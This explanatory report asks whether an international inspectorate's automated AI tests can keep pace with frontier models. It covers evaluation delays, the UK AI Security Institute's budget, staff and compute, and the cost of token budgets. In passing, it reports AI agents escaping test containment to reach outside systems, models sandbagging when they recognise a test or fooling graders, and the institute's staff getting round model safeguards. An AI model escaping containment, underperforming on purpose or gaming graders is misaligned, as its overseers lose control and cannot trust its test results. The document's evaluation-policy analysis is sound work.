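# Can an international inspectorate's automated AI tests keep pace with frontier models?

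## What the inspectorate would do and what keeping pace means

*Frontier models* are the most capable AI models at a given date. A few companies train them, and the leading ones are in the United States and China. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test these models for abilities that could do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur with dangerous biology. The institutes depend largely on the companies' consent, and each answers to its own government. An *inspectorate* would test AI models for many states, which would set it up under an agreement and receive its reports. None existed in early December 2026.

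*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether states keep nuclear material to peaceful uses. National institutes would first evaluate frontier models and form a network, then a series of summits would settle the safeguards, and only after that would the agency monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. The nuclear comparison appeals to Belfield because the AI industry is so concentrated, which would leave inspectors few companies to visit. Between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods under nuclear export controls, while many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have one to three companies. The comparison is weaker on timing, because frontier models change from year to year while uranium does not,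 and Belfield allows that building such institutions may take years or decades.

People usually hope to close that mismatch with *automated testing*, in which AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) run, grade or write the tests under human supervision. The inspectorate's *evaluator model* is the model that drives its agents.

### From task to report

A capability test starts from a concern, such as that a model could take over a company's network without human help. Testers turn the concern into tasks with checkable results. For example, a task might use a simulated network of a few machines, with a secret string of characters stored in a file on the last one. The model receives a written goal and a command line, and it succeeds if it returns the string. Testers must build the machines, confirm that the task is possible, and time skilled people doing it. These times put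 the results on a common scale called the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. AI agents can draft tasks, build the simulated machines, and attempt the tasks to find faults. People still have to decide which harms matter and whether the simulated network resembles a real one.

The next step is *elicitation*, getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. A bare question reveals little of what a model can do. The result depends on the wording of the instructions, the software tools the model can use, and the *token budget*, the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model may process and produce in one attempt, which determines most of the attempt's cost. Much of elicitation is trial and error, which suits agents because they can try hundreds of combinations overnight and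 keep whichever works best.

The model makes several attempts at each task, because it may fail once and succeed the next time. The attempts run inside a closed computing environment, and agents can start them in large numbers, restart the ones that crash and watch for a model that gets outside the environment. This monitoring is necessary. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists two more cases of models reaching outside systems. All three happened in testing before release, and an inspectorate would be running the same kind of test on the same kind of model.

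One line of code can check the secret string, but an expert has to grade a plan for a laboratory procedure against a marking scheme, or recheck a sample of the marks if an evaluator model does the grading. A person or an evaluator model also has to read the record of each attempt to see whether the tested model solved the task or found a way round it. The report then gives the share of tasks solved, the conditions, and a comparison with people or with earlier models. The figures that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, published in December 2025 are typical. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and that a model first completed an expert-level task that year. Agents can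 draft all of this, but states may act on a judgement that a model has become dangerous, and will want a person to answer for that judgement.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that returns the secret string can do the task, but failure shows only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that budget. A better tester might have got more out of it. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that when the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for attack skills, the model did better with more computing resources, which suggested that further gains were likely beyond the amount the testers used.

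The number of attempts has the same effect. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of independent attempts, a tester who allows ten attempts has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no success, and may well record that the model cannot do the task. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A model might also deliberately underperform if it recognises a test, and a larger budget would not reveal that.

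Scores can also overstate a model's ability if it has seen the answers in its training data or fooled the grader, so a score is a lower bound only when the test is free of such errors. Even then, the bound applies to ability at the task and is a poor guide to real-world damage. Computing reports the institute's caution that it tested the model under controlled conditions and gave it explicit instructions and access. But elicitation methods improve after a test, so a model cleared in March may be able to do more in September without having changed. States that rely on the result would have to set their thresholds some way below the level of ability they consider dangerous.

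### Three delays

People who say that testing is too slow may have any of three delays in mind, and the remedies differ.

*Access delay* is the time from when a model exists in a laboratory to when a tester first uses it. *Early access*, which lets outside testers use a model before its release, shortens this delay. Testers can do little about it alone, because the developer holds the model and a government may have power over the developer. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, and the report reached the House of Commons that month. In June a US government directive had required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled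 both models for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. A similar directive could block most of an international inspectorate's staff, because most of them would be foreign nationals wherever they worked.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so that anyone with enough computers can run it. The access delay for such a model ends at publication at the latest, but by then nobody can recall the model.

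*Test delay* is the time from when a model gains a new capability to when testers have a test that can measure it. Once every recent model solves all the tasks in a suite, the scores no longer distinguish strong models from much stronger ones, so testers must write harder tasks and measure how long skilled people take to complete them. Testers can eliminate this delay by building hard tasks in advance, but that takes money, staff and a good guess about what models will be able to do next.

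The *evaluator gap* is the number of months by which the evaluator model trails the best model under test. An inspectorate that buys its evaluator model on the open market gets the best released model, but the model under test may not have been released yet. The inspectorate could close the gap by letting the new model grade itself, but then the grader would have whatever fault the test was looking for. The gap matters more when grading requires judgement than when code can check the answer, as with the secret string.

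A tester can easily be quick in one respect and slow in another. A national institute with a good relationship to a developer might receive a model weeks before release and have nothing to give it but tasks that the previous model already solved. A university group with an ingenious new test might have to wait for the release like any other customer. If a capability is new with a given model, and one counts from the day the model exists, the result arrives after

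max(A, T) + R,

where A is the access delay, T the test delay and R the time needed to run and grade the test. With an access delay of three months and a test delay of six, an agreement that gave the inspectorate instant access would not bring the result forward by a day. The evaluator gap works through T and R, since weaker agents write easier tasks and leave more of the grading to people.

How much a given delay matters depends on the *doubling time*, the time in which the frontier's time horizon doubles. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the British institute estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months and then, by February 2026, at under five, and the strongest models have since improved faster still. Over a total delay of L months, the frontier's horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/D), where D is the doubling time in months.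 For a six-month delay, that factor is about 1.7 when D is eight and about 2.3 when D is five, so an inspectorate that worked as fast as before would have fallen further behind. Keeping pace therefore means holding the total delay to a small fraction of the doubling time and shortening it whenever the doubling time shortens. This calculation assumes that the trend in cyber tasks continues, and it doesn't cover biology, where the trend may be quite different.

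### Where the proposals stand

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, is the nearest thing to a political mandate for an inspectorate. Finland's President, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. It carries 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. They ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with "sufficient access to assess risks", and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

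The key word in the statement is "explore". The statement is not binding, creates no agency, names no thresholds and sets up no testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. An inspectorate made up only of the signatories would have no legal authority over the American and Chinese laboratories whose models it most needed to inspect.

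President Trump answered the next day in his speech to the General Assembly, rejecting any attempt "to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*). He added that the United States would watch the technology through its own Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had already backed the idea of an institution and asked the countries leading in AI to share information on safety risks. China's position is harder to read, because Xi Jinping urged international cooperation on AI in July, as Gulf News notes, yet China did not sign.

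Britain, also absent from the list, has its own plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, but none commits anyone to an inspectorate. It also promises draft international standards from the AI Security Institute before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The United States and China, both missing from the September statement, belong to the G20. The compact needs the support of both, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) observes, but one of them has just rejected the idea in public. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until the summit, The Straits Times' *Britain’s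 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports.

On 4 December he was still due to present his ideas to the G20 in Florida later that month, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The General Assembly had scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, as a step towards a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. In the meantime, a network of national institutes from ten members, including the United States and Britain, shares methods but does not carry out inspections. It completed its first joint guidance on good testing practice in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

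### Can it keep up?

The most pessimistic answers come from people who do the testing or review it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. This gap concerns validity, unlike the "evaluator gap", which concerns age. It exists partly because models can increasingly tell a test from real use, and even an inspectorate with no delays would face it. Britain's AI Security Institute is concerned about speed. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) holds that progress has "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems". In November its staff wrote to the Prime Minister that capabilities could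 outrun the ability to oversee them, though they called themselves highly uncertain. Both judgements deserve weight because they come from people with unusual access. But the institute detected the shortening of the doubling time with its own tests, so those tests still worked on that measure at least.

A more hopeful answer is that testing can keep up if states supply access and money. The September signatories assume this when they ask for mandatory testing, and so does the British government. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was learning "to understand these systems as they evolve, not after the fact". Access depends largely on whether states can compel it. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that laboratories were unlikely to open up voluntarily and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. That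 condition gives a single country leverage only if the laboratories want its market. Testing also costs more as safeguards improve, because testers need more hours per model to assess them. The institute's attackers once needed minutes to find a general way round a model's safety rules and, one generation later, several hours, roughly a 40-fold rise by the department's account.

The remaining camp would change the doubling time instead of the delay. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeatedly called for slower development, and his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, combines independent evaluators with measures for managing the pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. A *training pause* is a halt, voluntary or agreed, to some or all training of new frontier models, which would give testers time to work through existing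 ones. A *compute cap* is an agreed upper limit on the computing power used to train a model. Computing power can be measured before training starts, whereas, as Belfield notes, capabilities often become known only after training or even after release. He also concedes that better algorithms would weaken the link between computing power and capabilities, so a cap would limit capabilities less each year. Either measure needs the consent of the same two governments that have stayed away from the inspectorate, and someone to check that nobody is training in secret.

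## The UK AI Security Institute: money, staff and compute

Britain's AI Security Institute already does much of what an international inspectorate would do, but for one government. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced it at an AI safety summit in November 2023. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* calls it one of the largest and best-funded government efforts to probe AI's catastrophic risks. Its spending is therefore a reasonable estimate of the most any state now openly spends on testing frontier models.

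### The budget

The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, which pays for testing and for research on safeguards and ways of keeping control of AI systems that don't behave as intended. The institute also lists more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. It had £100 million in public funding in January 2025, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), and by May 2026 The New York Times put the government's backing at £360 million. That is about five and a half times the annual figure, so it is presumably a total over several years.

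No other published budget comes close to the British institute's. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth as much, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. In October 2024 the Biden administration told the American institute to work with the National Security Agency, the country's signals intelligence service, on classified evaluations, and the $10 million would not include the agency's own spending on them. The comparison also leaves out China, which has a similar institute.

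The institute's budget is about to grow. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports an extra £120 million for the institute, announced on 24 October. *Budget Bytes*, from the British technology industry's trade association, techUK, places the money in the autumn Budget, within a package of at least £415 million for AI security. Neither account gives the years the £120 million covers. Spread evenly over three years, it would raise the budget to £106 million a year. If it covers a single year, the budget would nearly triple, to £186 million. The largest item in the package is a separate £165 million biosecurity initiative, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will add credits for using their models worth up to £200 million, or three times the institute's current annual budget.

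### Half a day of revenue

The institute's budget is often compared with a company's income to show how badly companies outspend testers. Its £66 million equals about half a day of Anthropic's revenue. At the exchange rate Reuters used in October, £66 million is about $88 million. In August 2026, Reuters cited a source who said Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which is about $178 million a day.

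The revenue figure is the weakest input. It comes from a single source, and it is an annualised figure, or run rate, which scales up a short recent period to a full year and can mislead when a company is growing fast. A budget is also better compared with spending than with revenue, though the gap is enormous either way. Anthropic's operating expenses last year were more than $12 billion, according to Reuters, or about $33 million a day, so the institute's budget would have covered them for less than three days.

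The ratio alone does not show that the institute must fall behind, because a tester needs only enough money to test models, not to train them or serve them to millions of customers. The institute's newest cyber test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in, and a model has to take control of the part that holds the research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The median run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. One per cent of the institute's annual budget, about $880,000, would pay for roughly 2,000 runs at the higher price.

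These costs are for runs by models that could do the task. Ruling out an ability costs more, and the institute has tested how scores change with the token budget. A full evaluation also covers many tasks in several fields. But the price per run would have to rise a great deal before the cost of running models became the main limit on a budget this size.

Building the test took longer than running it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that the institute's staff said a model solved it the first time they used the test. The slower model's median run took 42.6 hours, so in the formula above, R was a matter of days and T was five months. If the institute's February estimate of the doubling time still held, the frontier's time horizon on cyber tasks at least doubled while the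 staff built the network.

The five months did produce some information. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the network distinguished one generation of models from the next. It could not show the limits of the two newer models' abilities because both solved it, and the test showed differences between them only in speed and cost. The institute's staff called the results a floor on what the models can do.

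The network's builders had also misconfigured a router, which let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network and so skip the first stage of the attack. The error got through even though the American security company SpecterOps helped the institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. More people with time to attack the network before the models did might have caught the error, but more money for running models would not have.

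### Staff and pay

The institute lists more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy, so its total is probably somewhat above the roughly 100 employees The New York Times counts. Many staff came from the companies whose models they now test. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI, and the leadership has also included people from Google DeepMind.

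Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000) at the institute, and many took large pay cuts to join, giving up what The New York Times calls "multimillion-dollar pay packages" at AI companies. Those packages may cover several years, because technology companies often pay partly in shares that employees receive over time. A $2 million package, the least that "multimillion" allows, would be worth $500,000 a year if it covered four years, more than two and a half times the institute's maximum. If it covered one year, it would be about ten times the maximum.

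Even with the new money, the institute could match the companies' pay for only a handful of specialists. Paying a hundred people $1 million each would cost about £75 million, more than its whole annual budget. Paying them the £145,000 ceiling would cost £14.5 million before pensions and payroll taxes, or 22% of the budget, which leaves room to hire more people on the same terms.

So the institute recruits on other grounds. Some staff described the job to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco straight out of Harvard. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion. A body with a hundred posts can fill many of them with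 people like this. An international inspectorate would find this harder, because it would probably have to spread posts among its member states and might bar people with recent ties to the companies it inspects.

The institute's leadership has changed quickly. Oliver Illott was director in November 2024, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026. The directors were de Zoete and Burnikell by 29 November 2026, when they wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute has also moved within government. Its website describes it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but GOV.UK, the government's central website, now lists it under the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister.

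The same staff may soon have more clients. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham said on 30 November that he was opening up the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, and he offered AI companies independent evaluation of their models. No government has come closer to offering an inspectorate's services, but the other countries get no say in what the institute tests or publishes.

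### Compute

The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in two public programmes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme. That is the value of all the machines, which the institute shares with other users. The institute does not publish a fixed share of processors or running time, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the computing it uses.

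The institute's computers are also less useful for frontier testing than their price suggests, because running a model on them requires its parameters, and the leading companies don't share theirs. TIME reports that British officials asked for them in 2023. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments, democratic or not, might then ask for the same, and the officials dropped the request. Under a compromise, the institute's testers instead used the models on the companies' servers. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests, and the testers agreed to put no classified information into the models. The testers asked a model about a harmless virus to find out whether it could help with a dangerous one.

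Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, told TIME he believed that, with the access the institute had, some experiments could be done only inside the laboratories. He did not rule out asking for the parameters again. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the institute's staff still received no information about how companies train their best models.

Public supercomputers help with research on smaller models and with testing open-weight models, which the institute can run itself. They could also run an open-weight evaluator model for the institute's testing agents. The institute would then not have to pay a company for its graders' tokens or depend on a company it is testing. But the evaluator gap would widen whenever the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. An inspectorate with a large computing budget but no access to closed models' parameters would face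 the same choice between an open-weight evaluator and a closed one.

### How many models, and in which fields

TIME reports that the institute tested 16 models in its first year, more than one a month, including at least three before release (Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet). At 16 models a year, its present budget would come to about £4 million a model, though the true cost would be lower because the budget also pays for research. The number of models is a poor measure of how thoroughly the staff tested each one. In January 2025 Irving said that the science of evaluation was too weak to rule out all risks, and that more confidence would take "a lot more resources".

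The AI Security Institute works on risks including cyber misuse, dual-use science (work that can serve both medicine and weapons), criminal misuse and autonomous systems. It also studies how AI might manipulate people and how to tell whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In chemistry and biology, it compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, which are harder to grade automatically than cyber tasks. Its autonomy tests include simplified versions of two tasks, speeding up AI research and copying a model from one computer to another. A model that succeeds at a simplified version may not succeed at the full task.

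The published results suggest that the staff can work quickly once they have a model and a suitable test. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Davies's team needed about six hours to get round the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in December 2025 that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% two years earlier, a comparison that took repeated measurement over those two years.

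All of this depends on the companies continuing to supply models. Kelly (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic might keep new models from the institute. No increase in its budget would replace them.

### The letter of 29 November

At Burnham's request, the institute published De Zoete and Burnikell's four-page letter to the Prime Minister on GOV.UK on 30 November, the day he answered questions about AI before a committee of MPs. The Straits Times reports that he read the letter's central judgement to the committee: the directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that capabilities could outrun oversight on the current course. They were more definite that today's safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

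Inc. Russia, a business news site, summarises the directors' reasoning. Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI the average researcher now directs agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Neither company is known to have fully automated the building of new models. The directors argue that partial automation is already risky, because agents could write more code and run more experiments than people can check. Companies would then use other AI systems to do the checking, and errors those systems missed could pass into the next generation of models.

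According to the letter, OpenAI's agents would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay in September, excluding shares, if the company had paid the prices it charges customers. Outside testers do pay those prices. The institute could afford to spend £29 million on agents, twice its £14.5 million in pay, but OpenAI's salaries are probably much higher, so the same ratio would buy each British tester much less help. If OpenAI's researchers earn double the institute's ceiling in cash, giving a hundred testers as much agent time would cost £58 million a year, almost the entire present budget. An outside tester can keep its spending small while it only runs tests, but it needs to spend more to match the speed at which a laboratory's own staff work.

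The letter also gives a reason to expect longer access delays. Companies now use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments and independent researchers could learn late what the models can do. A six-day test is of little help if the laboratory has already used the model for half a year to build its successor.

The directors based this judgement on three years of the institute's own research, and they have seen evidence that few outsiders see. They also have an interest, since a government that shares their worry is more likely to fund them. They called their conclusions conjecture and said that they did not know when progress would speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power and training data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. They also noted that much of the evidence about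 automated research comes from the companies' own estimates, which the institute cannot easily check. A reader who doubts the forecast can still accept the narrower complaint that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often have no way to verify that they stay within that limit.

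## What a thorough test costs: the UK institute's token-budget experiments

A tester checking a developer's claims about a model has to decide how many tokens the model may use before the test stops. A small allowance keeps the bill low, but it ends some attempts that would have succeeded later. During 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models far larger allowances than testers usually do. This raised its estimates of what the models could do and how fast they were improving, and it also raised the price of a test that states could rely on.

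### Why more tokens raise a score

At each step, an agent reads the record of its work so far, writes a command and gets back the result. Most of the token budget therefore goes on re-reading that record. If the record averages 65,000 tokens, a run reaches 50 million tokens after about 770 steps, and the agent may have written only a million of them.

More steps let the model recover from mistakes. In a simulated network, it might try a stolen password on the wrong machine, read the error and, an hour later, find another way in. A tester can also use the extra tokens for several fresh attempts, which helps when an early wrong guess would spoil a single long attempt. Either way, the model needs some sign of whether it is making progress. AISI's July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability* reports that the gains were largest where agents could check their own work, for example by running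 code or trying an exploit.

Tests with small token budgets are especially likely to miss a model's ability to complete long tasks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into The Last Ones, one of its simulated company networks. No model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded the same failure for every model, strong or weak.

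### What larger budgets revealed

Until late 2025 testers had good reason to keep budgets small, because models lost track of long jobs and extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests by AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills. Each ran some of its private cyber tasks on models from before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. The newer models, however, made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually set. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

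The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which is about 4.6 doublings at a little over five points each. The first doubling adds 2 million tokens per attempt, while the last adds 25 million for about the same gain.

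The runs were still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. Irregular's costs ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. Both organisations tested only cyber tasks, and AISI says its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to determine the true success rates.

The two organisations also propose choosing the budget at which the total cost of all attempts, divided by the number of successes, is lowest. This suits an estimate of what an attack would cost a criminal who is careful with money, but it is less suitable for setting a danger threshold, because a state that needs to break into one particular network would keep paying long after the cost per success starts to rise.

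McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), all of whom work at the institute, studied the question beyond cyber tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five public tests. Each model made five attempts per task with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five without. The researchers added earlier results on 71 of AISI's short cyber tasks and on The Last Ones, which brought the total to 12 models and the largest budget to 100 million tokens. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, from going beyond the largest budget that testers normally use.

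| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
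| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The spread around the two large gains was nearly as big as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The software gains in the table are small, while AISI's briefing reports a rise of about 25% on the same two tests. They differ because the briefing starts from 1 million tokens, whereas the table starts from budgets that were already large enough to capture most of the benefit. On the cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their ceiling is unknown.

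Newer models gained most from large token budgets, solving harder tasks, and solving them more reliably, on nearly every test. The testers' other choices also affected scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model answer repeatedly added 25 points when it was told whether it was right and 9 when it was not. Splitting one long attempt into ten short ones raised the average score on HealthBench from 0.50 to 0.78, but made three of the newer models slightly worse on FrontierMath. An inspectorate therefore could not use one procedure for every field. Telling the model that it has succeeded is realistic for cyber tasks, because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but much less so for a laboratory plan that nobody has yet carried out.

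McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources, including developers' own reports, and found that 42 gave no token limit. Without that limit, a state can't tell whether a low score means the model was weak or the token budget was too small. AISI now wants testers to publish a curve of score against tokens. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Brown wants developers' safety frameworks to account for high budgets as well.

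### The budget changes the measured pace

AISI measures its cyber time horizon at an 80% success rate. In July 2026 the frontier's horizon was roughly 2 hours at a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the trend is also steeper at the larger budget, by about 60% among models from the past year. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the horizon's doubling time as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. Both are shorter than AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months, which covered models since late 2024.

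During a delay of length L, the frontier's horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/D), where D is its doubling time. Over six months, that is about fivefold with a doubling time of 79 days, the middle of the range at the small budget, and about sixteenfold with 45 days. An inspectorate that used only small-budget tests would believe it was much closer to the frontier than it was.

These doubling times are rough. Estimates of long horizons rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the AI Security Institute kept its cap of 2.5 million tokens partly because, without it, the newest models succeeded too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, because it is the same in the institute's cyber results and several of the public tests.

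AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, though it has not yet published the analysis. With five attempts per model on each task, some of these reversals would occur by chance. If the rest are real, a tester can't save money by giving a new model only the tasks its predecessor failed, and can't treat the newest model as the upper limit for every kind of harm.

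### One campaign at current prices

The token bill for a test campaign is tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices per million tokens of $10 for new input, $12.50 for input that is also stored for re-reading, $1 for each re-reading of stored input and $50 for output. If 94% of the tokens are re-read from storage, 4% are newly stored and 2% are output, as in the run of 770 steps, a million tokens cost $0.94 + $0.50 + $1.00 = $2.44. Without storage, they would cost about $10.80, more than four times as much, because the agent would re-read its history at full price.

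The table is based on five attempts at each of AISI's 71 short cyber tasks, or 355 attempts per round. A full evaluation would need many rounds, because testers cover several fields and try different instructions and tools in each. The figure of fifty rounds assumes five fields with ten combinations of instructions and tools in each. This is probably generous, since testers can try most combinations with a small token budget first.

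| Token budget per attempt | One attempt | One round (355 attempts) | Fifty rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $6.10 | $2,200 | $108,000 |
| 50 million | $122 | $43,300 | $2.2 million |
| 1 billion | $2,440 | $866,000 | $43 million |

The table assumes that every attempt uses its whole budget. Many stop early because the model succeeds, and AISI's average of $10 against a maximum near $60 suggests that the true cost could be as little as a sixth of these figures. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, is a fifth of Astra's price, so the middle round would cost about $8,700 with it.

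Running the models is a minor expense only if testers keep the token budget small. At 2.5 million tokens, fifty rounds on each of 16 models a year would cost about $1.7 million, or 2% of the institute's present budget. At 50 million tokens they would cost about $35 million, or about 40% of the institute's budget, and at a billion tokens they would cost nearly eight times its entire budget.

### What Epoch AI paid

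Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has published the cost of testing models on very hard tasks. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked five models to prove or disprove 68 unsolved problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, using Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

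They then tried Astra again, less systematically and with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five problems for more than $220,000, compared with two for roughly $20,000 in the original run. The average cost per solved problem rose from about $10,000 to $44,000. Astra solved two of the three extra problems in only one of three attempts, so a single attempt on each would probably have missed them. A further 172 attempts on 56 other problems solved nothing. Testers have to pay for such failures too, because they are the only evidence that a model can't do something.

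Astra was unreleased and had no list price, so Epoch's software charged its tokens at an older model's rate. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the scores. Their $20,000 figure matches the intended limits, but at the real prices the failed attempts in that run alone cost more than $35,000. An inspectorate with early access would need to agree on prices before testing or set its limits in tokens.

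Developers' own figures look far lower. OpenAI put the tokens needed to find solutions to ten open mathematics problems at roughly $2,000, in an announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The quoted sentence does not make clear whether that sum includes failed attempts or problems that OpenAI tried and left out. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) complains that the companies behind the most impressive results have disclosed little about how they got them.

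Even $220,000 of testing missed some solutions. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions were in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. OpenAI may have used a stronger model or spent much more, but the record does not show which.

### Is testing cheap next to training?

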